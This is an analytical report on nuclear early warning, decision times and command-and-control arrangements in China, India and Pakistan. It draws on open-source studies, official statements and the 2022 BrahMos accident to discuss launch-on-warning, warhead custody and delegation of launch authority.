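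Outsiders have not been able to confirm the loading. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, found too little evidence of it in commercial satellite images, though the Pentagon may have used informants or intercepted communications. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that some silos had lids that did not open properly. Even with early warning, a missile could not launch in time if its lid took half an hour to open. That spring, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs.

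Analysts also cite a November 2021 drill in which officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the battalion commander ordered the troops to "launch on the spot" before the enemy missile landed. Kristensen and colleagues see this as practice for launch on warning, but note that the Chinese account does not specify whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles. It is weak evidence about nuclear policy. The commander seems to have decided alone, which is believable for a conventional unit in wartime but contradicts everything China has published about central control of nuclear weapons. The drill does show that Chinese crews practise firing within five minutes of a warning.

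#### Whether China has changed its policy

The Pentagon reads the silos, satellites and drills as signs that China intends to launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists think the same evidence could equally mean that China wants to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, not necessarily on warning. They argue that China has long planned to fire its older silo missiles before an enemy could destroy them, and that the new warning network might also serve a future missile defence. They add that the United States and Russia have similar missiles and sensors and call the arrangement stabilising. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) supports part of this argument with Chinese-language sources. Zhang thinks China has always wanted a reliable ability to strike back, but now wants it against the United States, whose precise weapons and missile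 defences could defeat a small force.

Zhang's explanation of China's motive fits the Pentagon's prediction quite well, because a government worried about losing its missiles has a good reason to launch them on warning. Analysts disagree about what China has already decided. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has all three elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture: warning sensors, forces it can launch at short notice, and a command system fast enough to connect them. But they do not think it has adopted the posture. Cheng thinks China is probably adopting it, at least for some silos.

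Whether the missiles carry warheads would be better evidence of China's readiness for prompt launch than its sensors are. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, in a seminar summary for Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, describes prompt launch as a major departure from China's practice of storing warheads separately, a practice that would delay retaliation by hours or even days. SIPRI estimates that China has deployed about 34 warheads, according to El Cronista. If both that estimate and the Pentagon's figure for loaded silos are right, no more than about a third of those silos hold missiles with warheads on them, and perhaps far fewer, because submarines may carry some of the 34. China would then have built most of the parts of an early warning counterstrike, but most of its silo missiles could not take part in one.

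Chinese officials and officers also disagree about whether such a launch would break China's no-first-use promise. The 2013 textbook says it would not. Fu Cong, while head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that launch on warning would violate the promise and called on all nuclear states to abandon the practice. The textbook's position is reasonable if the attack is real, because the enemy has already fired, but not if the warning is false. It therefore matters how China would confirm a warning.

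The Pentagon thinks the radars can "probably" corroborate an alert from the satellites. Korda infers that China is building something like the American and Russian systems, which require two different kinds of sensor to agree. Richter and Tom doubt that China has such a rule. They find Chinese specialists more interested in speed and in merging data from different sensors, which can hide whether two of them independently saw the same missile. They also cite a Rocket Force research director who won official praise for removing security measures that slowed command. They admit that outsiders cannot settle the question with high confidence. Korda's evidence is about equipment, while theirs is mostly about attitudes in technical journals, so both could be right if China can check an alert with two kinds of sensor but doesn't require its commanders to wait for the second.

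### India

In the early 2000s, India bought two Green Pine radars from Israel, which had designed them to track ballistic missiles for its Arrow interceptors. India's Defence Research and Development Organisation worked with their manufacturer, Elta, on a larger version called Swordfish. Officials first gave Swordfish's range as about 600 kilometres and later set a target of 1,500. From northern India, a radar with a 600-kilometre range can cover much of Pakistan, and one with a 1,500-kilometre range could reach into Tibet and parts of Xinjiang if the Himalayas did not block the lowest angles.

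These radars serve India's missile defence programme, and a test on 24 July 2024 provides a rare official measure of how quickly it can respond. According to the defence ministry, a target missile took off from Dhamra, on the Odisha coast, at 4.20 p.m. Radars on land and at sea detected it, and an interceptor took off at 4.24 p.m. Four minutes is close to the best India could expect, because the crews knew that a missile was coming and roughly where it would fly, though much of the delay may have been deliberate, since the interceptor had to wait until the target was in reach.

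India has added other sensors that could help detect an attack. INS *Dhruv*, a ship commissioned in 2021, carries radars that can track missiles from the sea. By the fighting in May 2025, the air force had received three of the five S-400 air-defence regiments India ordered from Russia in 2018. Indian newspapers reported in December 2024 that the government was negotiating to buy a Russian Voronezh radar, which can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away and would be much more useful against China than against Pakistan. In August 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced Mission Sudarshan Chakra, a plan for a national air and missile shield by 2035, which would need a far denser network of radars.

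India has never announced a satellite that detects missile launches by their heat. In October 2024 the government approved 52 new surveillance satellites, to be launched over several years. Satellites of this kind photograph an area or scan it with radar as they pass over. They could show Pakistani launchers leaving their garrisons, perhaps days before an attack, but would record a launch only if one happened to be overhead at the time.

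The Indian Air Force combines its radar tracks in the Integrated Air Command and Control System, a network that would presumably show a missile to air-defence commanders first. The government has not disclosed how a warning would then reach the Strategic Forces Command, the national security adviser or the prime minister. Because India has promised not to strike first, it needs such a warning less urgently than a state that plans to launch on warning.

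### Pakistan

Pakistan has no publicly known radar built to warn of ballistic missiles. Its air force has American and Chinese ground radars, including the American TPS-77, which can detect a high-flying aircraft at about 450 kilometres. It also flies Swedish Erieye radar aircraft, which can detect low-flying targets from above. In 2021 the army introduced the Chinese HQ-9/P air-defence system, whose radar covers a smaller area. Some of these radars could detect a ballistic missile in part of its flight. But an air-defence radar usually searches low angles for aircraft, while a warhead falls steeply from above the atmosphere at several times an aircraft's speed.

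Pakistan may fill part of this gap with Chinese equipment. Its government announced in June 2025 that China had offered it the HQ-19 missile-defence system, KJ-500 radar aircraft and stealth fighters. An HQ-19 battery would include a radar designed to track ballistic missiles. However, the offer may not lead to deliveries, and Pakistan's defence minister soon played down the reports about the fighters.

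China has launched several imaging satellites for Pakistan since January 2025. They give it a better view of Indian bases, but none is known to detect missile launches. China's infrared satellites would probably detect an Indian launch, but neither government has disclosed any arrangement for passing a warning to Pakistan, and the warning would have to arrive almost at once to be useful.

China and Pakistan may already share less time-sensitive information. In July 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of the Indian army, claimed that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the fighting in May. Field Marshal Asim Munir, Pakistan's army chief, rejected allegations of outside support. Even if Singh was right, live information about the location of Indian units is very different from an automatic alert that one of them has just fired.

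Pakistan's air force runs an Air Defence Operations Centre that receives radar tracks. The Strategic Plans Division would need the warning quickly if nuclear forces were to disperse, but Pakistan has not described the link between the centre and the division.

### How much time is left to decide

The shorter the distance between two states, the less time either has to detect a missile attack. A missile fired from Islamabad at Delhi, roughly 680 kilometres away, would arrive in about 6.2 minutes if it took off at 45 degrees over a flat Earth with no air resistance. With a launch speed of v, its range R would be v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its flight time would be √2 × v/g. Substituting for v gives a flight time of √(2R/g), which for this distance is √(2 × 680,000/9.81), or 372 seconds.

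A real missile takes a little longer because its engine takes time to accelerate it. An attacker can shorten the flight by using a flatter path. With a launch angle of 30 degrees, the same trip takes about 4.7 minutes, and the missile needs to be only about 7 per cent faster. The flat-Earth formula underestimates flight times over long distances. It gives 24 minutes for 10,000 kilometres, whereas the most efficient path over a round Earth takes about 32. The usual figure of 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile is therefore about right.

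The table subtracts the time taken by each step of the chain from four missile flight times. For China, it uses the Pentagon's upper figure of four minutes for the alert. India has published no such figure, so the table uses assumed times of two minutes for a missile from Pakistan and three for one from Xinjiang, which has to climb higher before an Indian radar can detect it. Every case includes three minutes to assess the data and get the leader on the line, and five to send the order and launch. The five-minute figure is an estimate for American land-based missiles by Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer. These times favor the defender because they are based on warheads already being on the missiles and everyone involved being awake.

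| Attack (times in minutes) | Flight | Alert | Assessment and call | Order and launch | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American intercontinental missile on a Chinese silo field | 30 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| American submarine missile on the same field from 4,000 km | 18 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Chinese missile on Delhi from 1,700 km | 10 | 3 | 3 | 5 | None (1 short) |
| Pakistani missile on Delhi from 680 km | 6.2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | None (about 4 short) |

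China's 18 minutes would shrink sharply if Xi waited for radar to confirm the satellite's alert. An intercontinental missile covers roughly 330 kilometres of ground a minute, so a radar near the silos that could see a warhead at 2,000 kilometres would detect it only about six minutes before impact. The order and launch would take five of those minutes, leaving Xi one minute to decide. A radar further forward on the missile's path could add several minutes. Cheng cites an estimate by Hans Kristensen that the posture would leave only "a couple of minutes of deliberation", which roughly matches this calculation for late confirmation. China would therefore have time to launch on warning, but Xi would have much more time to decide if China relied on the satellites alone.

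The United States accepts a similar trade-off when its forces abroad face missiles with short flight times. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) finds that American rules for warning in a regional theatre tolerate possible false warnings to gain time. That makes sense for telling troops to take cover, because a false alarm does them little harm, but it would be reckless in deciding on a nuclear launch.

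India cannot launch on warning against Pakistan even under these favourable assumptions, but it does have time to fire interceptors, send leaders to a shelter and warn its nuclear forces to expect an order. Pakistan would face the same flight time with poorer sensors. It would have even less time if India fired from near the border, since a missile from 350 kilometres away takes about 4.5 minutes. Pakistan's first certain evidence of a ballistic missile attack might be an explosion. In 2003, the physicists Zia Mian, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana also concluded that such short flights made early warning in South Asia of little use for deciding on retaliation.

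For both countries, the more useful warning comes days earlier, from signs such as troops moving to the border and missile units leaving their bases. These signs are ambiguous, because an army that disperses its launchers to protect them looks much like one preparing to fire.

### The BrahMos accident of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody died. The accident is the best public evidence of how well Pakistan's sensors work against a single missile in peacetime.

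Major General Babar Iftikhar, the Pakistani military's spokesman, gave an account the next day. At 6.43 p.m. the Air Defence Operations Centre detected a fast-moving object inside India, which the air force traced to the area around Sirsa in Haryana. It first appeared to be heading for an Indian firing range, then suddenly turned towards Pakistan. It crossed the border at about 40,000 feet, travelled 124 kilometres into Pakistani airspace at up to three times the speed of sound, and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6.50 p.m. Airliners were flying in the area at the time.

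By this account, Pakistan's radars performed well, finding the missile over India and following it to the ground, though Pakistan did not shoot it down. But at 40,000 feet the missile was about as easy to see as an airliner. The BrahMos can also fly a few metres above the ground, where it is harder to detect.

India describes the BrahMos as a conventional weapon, but the radar track could not show whether the missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The track also could not show whether the launch was deliberate, what the target was or whether more missiles would follow. Even a day later, Iftikhar spoke of a "high-speed flying object" and left India to explain it. The missile flew for seven minutes after Pakistan detected it, and for much of that time it seemed to be heading for a range in India, so Pakistan's leaders could not have held a meaningful discussion before it landed.

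Pakistan knew that its army and India's had renewed their ceasefire in Kashmir a year earlier, that no crisis was under way, and that only one missile had come. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. Neither government has confirmed that report. If it is accurate, Pakistan avoided a serious mistake by waiting, and it could wait because one unexplained missile did not threaten its ability to retaliate.

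Pakistan complained that India had not reported the accident over the hotline between the two armies' directors-general of military operations. India said nothing publicly until 11 March, two days after the launch and one day after Iftikhar's press conference. It then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and expressed regret. Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad, demanded a joint investigation and asked whether the missile could destroy itself in flight.

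India and Pakistan's agreements did not clearly cover the incident. A 2005 agreement requires each country to notify the other before testing ballistic missiles, but not cruise missiles. A 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, and India did not consider the incident to be one.

The ministry's first statement had suggested an equipment fault, but India's inquiry blamed people. In August 2022 the air force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. One of them challenged the dismissal in the Delhi High Court, where more detail emerged in 2024. According to Indian press reports, the air force told the court that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached to a junction box, and that the officers had failed to stop the launcher's commander from committing an unsafe act. The officer who brought the case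 argued that the unit had received training only for maintenance. India has not published the inquiry's full findings. Pakistan called the result inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint investigation, which India never accepted.

Pakistan had far less time in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos missiles on purpose. One target was Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's army headquarters. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the prime minister, said in a television interview that July that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile coming towards the base carried a nuclear warhead. His figure is not a measurement, but it is plausible, because a BrahMos flying at 15 metres would cross the radar horizon about 29 kilometres away and cover that distance in roughly half a minute.

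## How an order reaches the weapons

A crew can fire a nuclear weapon only when it has a working launcher, a warhead fitted to it, and the order or code that releases it. Governments can keep these apart in peacetime for safety and bring them together as a crisis grows. Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that every nuclear state at some point gives its forces the physical ability to use the weapons, whether or not it also gives them the authority, and that the question is when. Chinese, Indian and Pakistani officials talk mostly about authority. Outsiders can sometimes see signs that forces have the physical ability, such as a missile submarine leaving port, but they can rarely tell whether the submarine has warheads on board.

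### Four kinds of launcher

Missile silos are the easiest places to send an order because they don't move. Engineers can connect them with buried cables, which can deliver an order within seconds. But the order can't be carried out if an enemy has already destroyed the silo or if the warhead is still in a depot.

A road-mobile launcher survives by hiding, but it loses its cable connection when it moves. The crew then has to rely on radio or satellite links, which an enemy can jam, or stop where it can connect to a buried line. If the warhead travels separately, its convoy also has to meet the launcher's.

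If an aircraft is to deliver the weapon, ground crews have to load it and the pilot has to take off before an enemy craters the runway. American bomber crews on Cold War alert had to turn back at a set point unless they received a further order to attack. China, India and Pakistan have not published their rules for an aircrew that loses contact.

Submarines are the hardest launchers to find and to reach, because seawater absorbs radio waves. A signal's field strength falls to about 37 per cent of its previous value with every 250/√f metres of seawater, where f is the frequency in hertz. That distance is 8 centimetres for a shortwave signal at 10 megahertz, 1.8 metres for a very-low-frequency signal at 20 kilohertz, and 25 metres at 100 hertz. If a receiver could still detect a signal after 11 of these steps, when the field is about one sixty-thousandth as strong, its antenna could be about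 20 metres deep at 20 kilohertz and about 280 metres deep at 100 hertz.

Transmitters for the lowest frequencies are very inefficient, which reduces the advantage of using those frequencies. Transmission is also slow. The US Navy's 76-hertz system, which closed in 2004, took about 15 minutes to send a three-letter code. Very-low-frequency radio can carry short text messages, but the submarine has to keep an antenna near the surface. Transmitting a reply could give away the submarine's position, so commanders may not know whether it has received the order.

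### China

#### From the commission to the launch crew

According to Cunningham, an order from the Central Military Commission's joint operations command centre probably goes to Rocket Force headquarters in north-west Beijing, then to one of six missile bases, and down through brigade and battalion to a launch company. Rocket Force headquarters can also send an order straight to a brigade, battalion or launch company. The commission can probably do the same, since it commands the force directly, but the evidence that it has a direct line to the launch crews is weaker.

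Skipping levels of command saves time and lets an order get through after an attack has destroyed a base headquarters. It also bypasses officers who might have questioned a garbled or forged order, so the launch company would depend more on its codes to tell whether the order was genuine.

Chinese sources call the network that carries these orders an automated command system. The missile force installed it in all its units around 1998. It also combines intelligence and lets distant commanders watch launch preparations on live video, but Cunningham reports no sign that it makes decisions. Newspaper reports from 2014 describe brigade headquarters with four separate computer networks, one reserved for command and cut off from the internet.

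#### Nuclear and conventional lines of command

The Rocket Force also operates conventional missiles, which analysts generally think have a separate line of command. In a war over Taiwan, the regional theatre command would probably direct conventional missile strikes as part of its own campaign, while nuclear orders would still come only from the commission. This would strengthen negative control, because a theatre commander could not release a nuclear weapon.

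The conventional and nuclear lines of command meet at the missile bases, which Cunningham found have both conventional and nuclear brigades. Kristensen and colleagues count about 45 missile brigades, about 34 of which operate nuclear-capable launchers or are upgrading to them. A DF-26 brigade could receive a conventional order from the theatre command and a nuclear order from the commission on the same day. Outsiders do not know whether it would use different codes or radios for each.

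#### Command posts and communications

Chinese missile units have basic, reserve and rear command posts, and may set up forward posts. According to Cunningham, staff occupy the reserve and rear posts only after the alert level rises, so these posts would be empty if a surprise attack came in a quiet period. That risk is tolerable if a nuclear attack would follow a period of rising tension, which Kristensen and colleagues think is probably the case.

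China's leaders have long had an underground command centre in the Western Hills outside Beijing. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing American officials, that China was building a much larger wartime command complex south-west of the capital. The Chinese military has also converted a few Boeing 737s and Y-8 transports into flying command posts, but there is no public evidence that these can send a nuclear order.

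The missile force has several ways to send an order, each with a different weakness.

| Link | How it carries a message | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | As light through buried glass fibres | A launcher has to stop at a connection, and an enemy can cut the cable |
| Microwave relay | Between towers within sight of each other | Losing one tower can break the chain |
| Troposcatter | By scattering microwaves off the lower atmosphere, over a few hundred kilometres | Needs powerful transmitters and large antennas |
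| Satellite | Through a relay in orbit | An enemy can jam it or attack the satellite |
| Very low and super low frequency radio | By long waves that enter seawater | Slow, and dependent on large fixed transmitters |

Cunningham's sources confirm that China uses cables, satellites and radio. The evidence for troposcatter comes mainly from equipment that analysts have identified in Chinese military media, and it does not show that troposcatter links carry nuclear orders. The missile force probably gained its own fibre-optic network in 1999, and it probably also uses cables that China laid for shared civilian and military traffic.

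Communications regiments have practised setting up a field network within 30 minutes and switching from radio to cable when an enemy jams their signals. If everything else fails, officers may carry the order to the missile unit in person. That could take hours, which might be acceptable for a retaliatory strike but would be too slow for an early warning counterstrike.

Someone must also survive to carry out the order. Kristensen and colleagues describe "role switch" training, in which the driver of a missile launcher also learns to fire the missile. This helps a unit retaliate after losing some of its members, but it also means that more people know how to launch a missile.

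#### The six alert stages

China's official account describes only two alert levels, peacetime and a higher one. Kristensen and colleagues give a fuller sequence, taken from the historians John Lewis and Litai Xue and from a 2024 study by American analysts.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standing war preparedness | Units keep their day-to-day readiness |
| Class 3 preparations | Missile bases speed up launch preparations and tighten security |
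| Class 2 preparations | Bases, including their air-defence and ground crews, move to maximum readiness |
| Class 1 preparations | Designated base commanders receive authority to launch once a formal order arrives |
| Preparatory order | Mobile units enter launch sites and silo crews carry out their pre-launch steps, to a precise timetable |
| Formal order | The commission authorises the use of nuclear weapons |

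Base commanders receive authority in Class 1 but must still wait for the commission's formal order, so this is not delegation. Cunningham describes a simpler, three-tier system in which warheads and missiles stay apart at the lowest tier. The two accounts probably describe the same process at different levels of detail.

This sequence suits a crisis that builds over days. China could not complete all six stages in the half-hour flight of an American missile, so an early warning counterstrike would require it to keep some units near the end of the sequence. The Pentagon says that part of the force is already at heightened readiness, and that brigades take turns at "high alert duty", with a battalion ready to launch rapidly. Kristensen and colleagues point out that such drills do not prove that the missiles carry warheads.

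#### Storing and mating the warheads

China keeps many of its warheads in a central depot under the Qinling mountains in Shaanxi province and others in regional stores. A unit called Base 67 oversees the stockpile. Each regional missile base has an "equipment inspection" unit that stores, maintains and moves the warheads for its brigades. Logistics regiments may then take them to the brigades by rail or road. Kristensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that brigade personnel would mate the warheads to missiles on site at the three new silo fields, while other brigades would have this done at their base.

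A train carrying warheads from the Qinling depot to the Hami silo field, roughly 1,600 kilometres away in a straight line, would take more than a day at an average of 60 kilometres an hour. Moving warheads to regional stores early in a crisis would shorten the last stage of the journey. At some newer sites, China is also building underground facilities that could serve as warhead stores. If it kept warheads next to the silos, satellites would detect much less of the preparation for war, but the commission would give up much of the protection that distance provides.

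SIPRI and Kristensen and colleagues both estimate that about 34 Chinese warheads are deployed, but this figure is less certain than it looks. It is based partly on American intelligence about land-based missiles during exercises, and partly on private remarks by American officials that submarines on patrol might carry armed missiles. A Type 094 submarine carries 12 missiles, so two submarines with one warhead per missile would account for 24 of the 34.

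China probably also has electronic locks on its weapons. Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with such controls in the 1990s, but it did not provide locks. Cunningham concludes that China probably developed its own or got help from Russia. Locks should have made it less necessary to store warheads separately, but China continued the practice even though it makes retaliation harder. Cunningham takes this as evidence that Chinese leaders put strict control ahead of the survival of their forces. Leaders might also have continued it because they did not fully trust the locks or the officers.

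#### Submarines and bombers

China cannot use these arrangements at sea. A submarine cannot collect its warheads from a mountain depot after an attack, and no liaison officer can deliver an order to it. Cunningham therefore thinks Chinese leaders may have to consider delegating launch authority to submarine crews, which they are not known to have done for land-based forces.

The Chinese specialist Wu Riqiang suggests that China's missile submarines and attack submarines receive orders through the same two super-low-frequency stations, in Shaanxi and Henan. If so, an enemy that bombed the stations to hamper the attack submarines would also cut off part of China's nuclear force. Chinese publications discuss adding airborne and satellite links. The navy could also protect and contact its submarines more easily if they patrolled close to the coast.

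On 6 July 2026 a Chinese missile submarine fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. The test is good evidence that the missile works, but weaker evidence about communications, because the crew presumably knew the launch was coming and nobody was jamming the order.

Even less is known about how orders reach China's bombers. China has given some of its H-6 aircraft a nuclear mission with an air-launched ballistic missile that may be nuclear-capable. The air force normally takes its orders through the theatre commands, so the Central Military Commission would need either a separate channel to those bombers or strict rules for using the ordinary one. China has not disclosed which it has.

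### India

An Indian order would presumably pass from the Political Council through the Executive Council to the Strategic Forces Command, but the government has never published the route. The last step is complicated because army crews operate the land-based missiles, the air force flies the nuclear-capable aircraft and the navy runs the submarines. The Strategic Forces Command must ensure that a nuclear order to an air base, for example, is not overlooked among orders for a conventional war.

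India has built several networks that could carry such an order. The air force opened a fibre-optic network in 2010, and in 2016 the government opened a Defence Communication Network linking the three services and the Strategic Forces Command. The navy and the air force also have their own communications satellites. Nuclear orders could plausibly use some of these links, with separate encryption and backup routes, but no official document confirms this.

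#### From separate parts to sealed missiles

For years after the 1998 nuclear tests, Indian officials and scholars described a system in which civilian atomic scientists held the nuclear cores, defence scientists held the other parts of the warheads, and the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft. No organisation could have used a weapon without the others. This would have delayed any use of a weapon, because the three groups had to meet to assemble it.

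Newer missiles fit this system poorly. India stores the Agni-V and the Agni-P in sealed canisters, which protect them from dust and moisture and allow crews to launch within minutes. Fitting a warhead later would mean opening the canister, so many analysts infer that technicians attach the warhead before sealing the missile inside. Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, also took reports of canisters as a sign that India would soon deploy some weapons. Khan is a former Pakistani brigadier who served in the Strategic Plans Division, so he knows the subject well but is not a neutral observer of India.

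It is plausible, but not proven, that India stores some canistered missiles with their warheads inside. India could keep most of these missiles without warheads in peacetime, or it could have designed the canister so that technicians can reach the missile's nose. Photographs of a closed canister cannot show whether the missile inside has a warhead. If some do, electronic locks matter much more, but the government has published nothing about them.

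#### India's submarines

India's submarines are stronger evidence that it has changed its old practice. In November 2018 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that INS *Arihant* had completed its first deterrence patrol. The patrol would not have deterred anyone who knew the submarine carried no warheads. An *Arihant*-class submarine can carry 12 short-range K-15 missiles, so the recent reports that India has deployed 12 warheads may refer to one submarine's load.

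India's navy sends very-low-frequency messages to submarines from INS *Kattabomman*, a shore station in Tamil Nadu whose antennas are too large to hide or move. In October 2024 the defence minister laid the foundation stone for a second station at Damagundam in Telangana, which would make the link much harder to destroy. Until it opens, an enemy could disable the first station and force submarines to rely on satellite or shortwave radio, which require them to raise an antenna to the surface.

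If transmissions stopped, an Indian submarine captain would have difficulty telling whether an attack had destroyed the government or the equipment had broken down. British prime ministers prepare for this by leaving each missile submarine a handwritten letter with instructions. India has not disclosed any equivalent. If a captain may never fire without a fresh order, the submarine could be unable to retaliate. Allowing the captain to fire after a long silence would mean delegating launch authority in advance.

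### Pakistan

In peacetime, Pakistan's missile crews train with their launchers in garrison while the Strategic Plans Division's security force guards the warheads elsewhere. Khan reports that the division studied other countries' systems and decided that nuclear forces needed a communications network separate from those of the army, navy and air force. The network has several backups, but their details are secret.

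The nuclear and conventional systems still share a National Command Centre, which combines information from satellites, drones and all three services into one picture. From there, leaders can direct a conventional war or deploy nuclear forces. In 2012 the military announced that it had used a "fully automated" command-support system during a cruise missile test. The announcement said the system showed leaders the state of their forces and the missile's path in real time, but did not describe automatic launch.

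Since Khan wrote, Pakistan has abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, to whom the Strategic Plans Division reported, and created the National Strategic Command. If the division still holds the warheads and codes while the new command holds the launchers, officers from both would have to cooperate before anyone could fire. Putting both organisations under one commander would get an order to the weapons faster but remove that safeguard. Pakistan has not said which arrangement it chose.

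#### Codes and custody

Khan believes that Pakistani warheads probably have codes built in at assembly. Crews could arm a weapon only after Pakistan's National Command Authority had authorised its use and the Strategic Plans Division had released the code. He also expects a rule requiring two or three people to act together. But he doubts that Pakistan has locks comparable to those the United States and the Soviet Union had during the Cold War. The Pakistani newspaper Daily Times reports an official claim that Pakistan has made coded locks, but adds that there is no authentic information about how they work.

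The timing of the code's release matters as much as the quality of the lock. If the division keeps the code in Rawalpindi until the last moment, a rogue officer cannot fire, but a loyal officer whose radio has failed cannot fire either. If the division sends the code out early with the warhead, the lock mainly stops thieves from using the weapon.

In a 2009 article in *CTC Sentinel*, Shaun Gregory, a British specialist on Pakistan, listed weaknesses in this system of custody. Pakistan had put much of its nuclear infrastructure in the north and west to keep it away from India, which placed it closer to the Pakistani Taliban. Militants had attacked military sites that Gregory linked to the nuclear programme, and he doubted that staff screening could catch every sympathiser. His account is now dated because it came before Pakistan introduced short-range nuclear missiles and tested a submarine-launched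 one, and before the Strategic Plans Division enlarged its security force. Insider threats and attacks on convoys remain a concern for any state that moves warheads in a crisis.

#### The submarine link

Pakistan's sea-based force is the least developed part of its arsenal. In November 2016 the navy opened its first very-low-frequency station, PNS *Hameed*, on the coast near Karachi. Two months later Pakistan tested the Babur-3, a nuclear-capable cruise missile, from an underwater platform. When Khan wrote, the navy had not decided whether its submarines would patrol continuously or stay in harbour until a crisis.

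Pakistan's submarines are diesel-electric, so they return to port more often than nuclear-powered ones and could load their warheads there as a crisis began. That would keep the weapons under central control for longer, but it would also expose the submarines to attack in port and make their departure an obvious signal to India. At sea, the loss of a single coastal station could leave them dependent on links that work only nearer the surface.

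#### Short-range weapons and early delegation

The longest-running argument about Pakistan's command system concerns the Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 to 70 kilometres that Pakistan first tested in 2011. Pakistan built it to deter a quick Indian armoured attack across the border. Crews would have to bring the Nasr close to the fighting, where Indian troops might overrun it, aircraft might bomb it, and jamming might cut it off from commanders in Rawalpindi. Critics argue that Pakistan would therefore have to let officers in the field decide when to fire.

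Pakistan denies this and insists that its National Command Authority would keep central control of every nuclear weapon, including short-range ones, under all wartime conditions. In September 2017 Prime Minister Shahid Khaqan Abbasi told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that Pakistan had no tactical nuclear weapons in the field, and that the same authority controlled its short-range weapons and all the others. Khan adds that commanders of conventional forces have no part in the decision, even if a Nasr unit is next to their troops.

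Khan is less confident than the official position about what would happen in a war. He thinks the system could lean towards "partial pre-delegation", under which officers who physically hold the weapons have standing instructions for a breakdown in communications. He sees three options for Pakistan in a crisis:

- send out complete weapons, with partial pre-delegation and as much central control as possible;
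- send out warheads and launchers separately, and mate them only on a further order;
- leave the weapons in their peacetime stores.

Khan considers the second option highly unlikely, because a surprise attack could leave Pakistan with weapons it could not use in time. The third is the safest against accidents, but he thinks it weakens deterrence. That leaves the first option. If Indian forces invade, Khan expects Pakistan to fear military defeat more than unauthorised use.

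Pakistan's laws may allow the chairman of its National Command Authority to delegate the power to launch nuclear weapons. The 2007 ordinance allowed the chairman to delegate any of his powers to the head of the Strategic Plans Division or to anyone else he chose. Khan understood the 2010 act to have kept a similar power. The existence of such a power does not show that any prime minister has delegated the power to launch, and a general power to delegate could just as well cover budgets and security clearances.

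The case for early delegation is weaker if it is based only on speed. An Indian column advancing at 5 kilometres an hour would take six hours to reach a Nasr battery 30 kilometres behind the border, which is ample time to ask Rawalpindi for an order if the link works. Jamming, air strikes and an attack on the leadership are much better reasons to give instructions in advance. Pakistan could also respond to these threats by adding links and backup command posts, which would cost more but preserve central control.

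The official denial and Khan's prediction can both be true. Pakistan may have no plan to let a battery commander decide when to start a nuclear war, but still send that commander a complete weapon, a code and instructions for what to do if radio contact is lost. In Narang's terms, the officer would have the ability to fire before receiving the authority, and only discipline and the other crew members would remain to prevent an unauthorized launch.

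### When the crews become able to fire

Of the three countries, China has historically waited the longest to give its land-based crews usable weapons. It can wait because it has a large territory, tunnels in which to hide launchers, and a policy of striking second. But the crews of any missiles assigned to early warning counterstrike would need warheads before an attack began.

India also promises not to strike first, so it has no need to hurry. Its old system of divided custody was at least as restrictive as China's, but its use of canisters and submarines now pushes it towards positive control. Pakistan has the strongest reason to mate its weapons early, because it threatens to use them against an invasion and has less room to hide them. Yet it may keep its few sea-based weapons under tighter peacetime control than India does, because its submarines do not yet make regular nuclear patrols.

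More reliable communications would ease the trade-off for all three countries. Hayes argues that better NC3 can also substitute for additional warheads, since a state that can count on its orders getting through needs fewer weapons to threaten retaliation. But rivals also monitor each other's nuclear forces. If Pakistan disperses Nasr batteries to help them survive an Indian attack, India may detect the radio traffic and convoys and begin moving its own missiles before Pakistan has decided to fire.

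## What the regional reviews found, from 2021 to 2026

Several studies describe nuclear command in a single Asian country, but few examine how different countries' systems affect one another. The broadest is the 2021 report by Hayes, which covers China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Hayes mainly argues that NC3 can itself cause nuclear risk, partly because each state reacts to what it sees its rivals' forces doing. Later reviews have added detail on China and on AI, but little evidence for or against that claim.

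### Where the 2021 report came from

Hayes wrote the paper for a workshop on weapons of mass destruction held by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, which works for nuclear disarmament. The network had assembled the participants in 2019, but the pandemic forced them to meet online, over four days in December 2020 (Hayes and Shetty, 2022, *Surveying the WMD Landscape in Asia-Pacific*). The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation in California, published the paper in its NAPSNet series in September 2021. Hayes was both the institute's director and the network's research director.

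Hayes's sources are uneven. He uses military documents that Nautilus obtained under freedom of information law for the United States. For China and Pakistan, he relies heavily on the papers by Cunningham and Khan, which Nautilus published in 2019. He admits that there is almost no public data on India's physical network, so he uses a former adviser's speech, theses from an American naval college and a blogger. For Pakistan's communications, he uses a 2007 article by Shaun Gregory, which he calls very dated. Gregory found the links fragile, open to jamming and attack, expensive to duplicate and hard to extend to mobile launchers.

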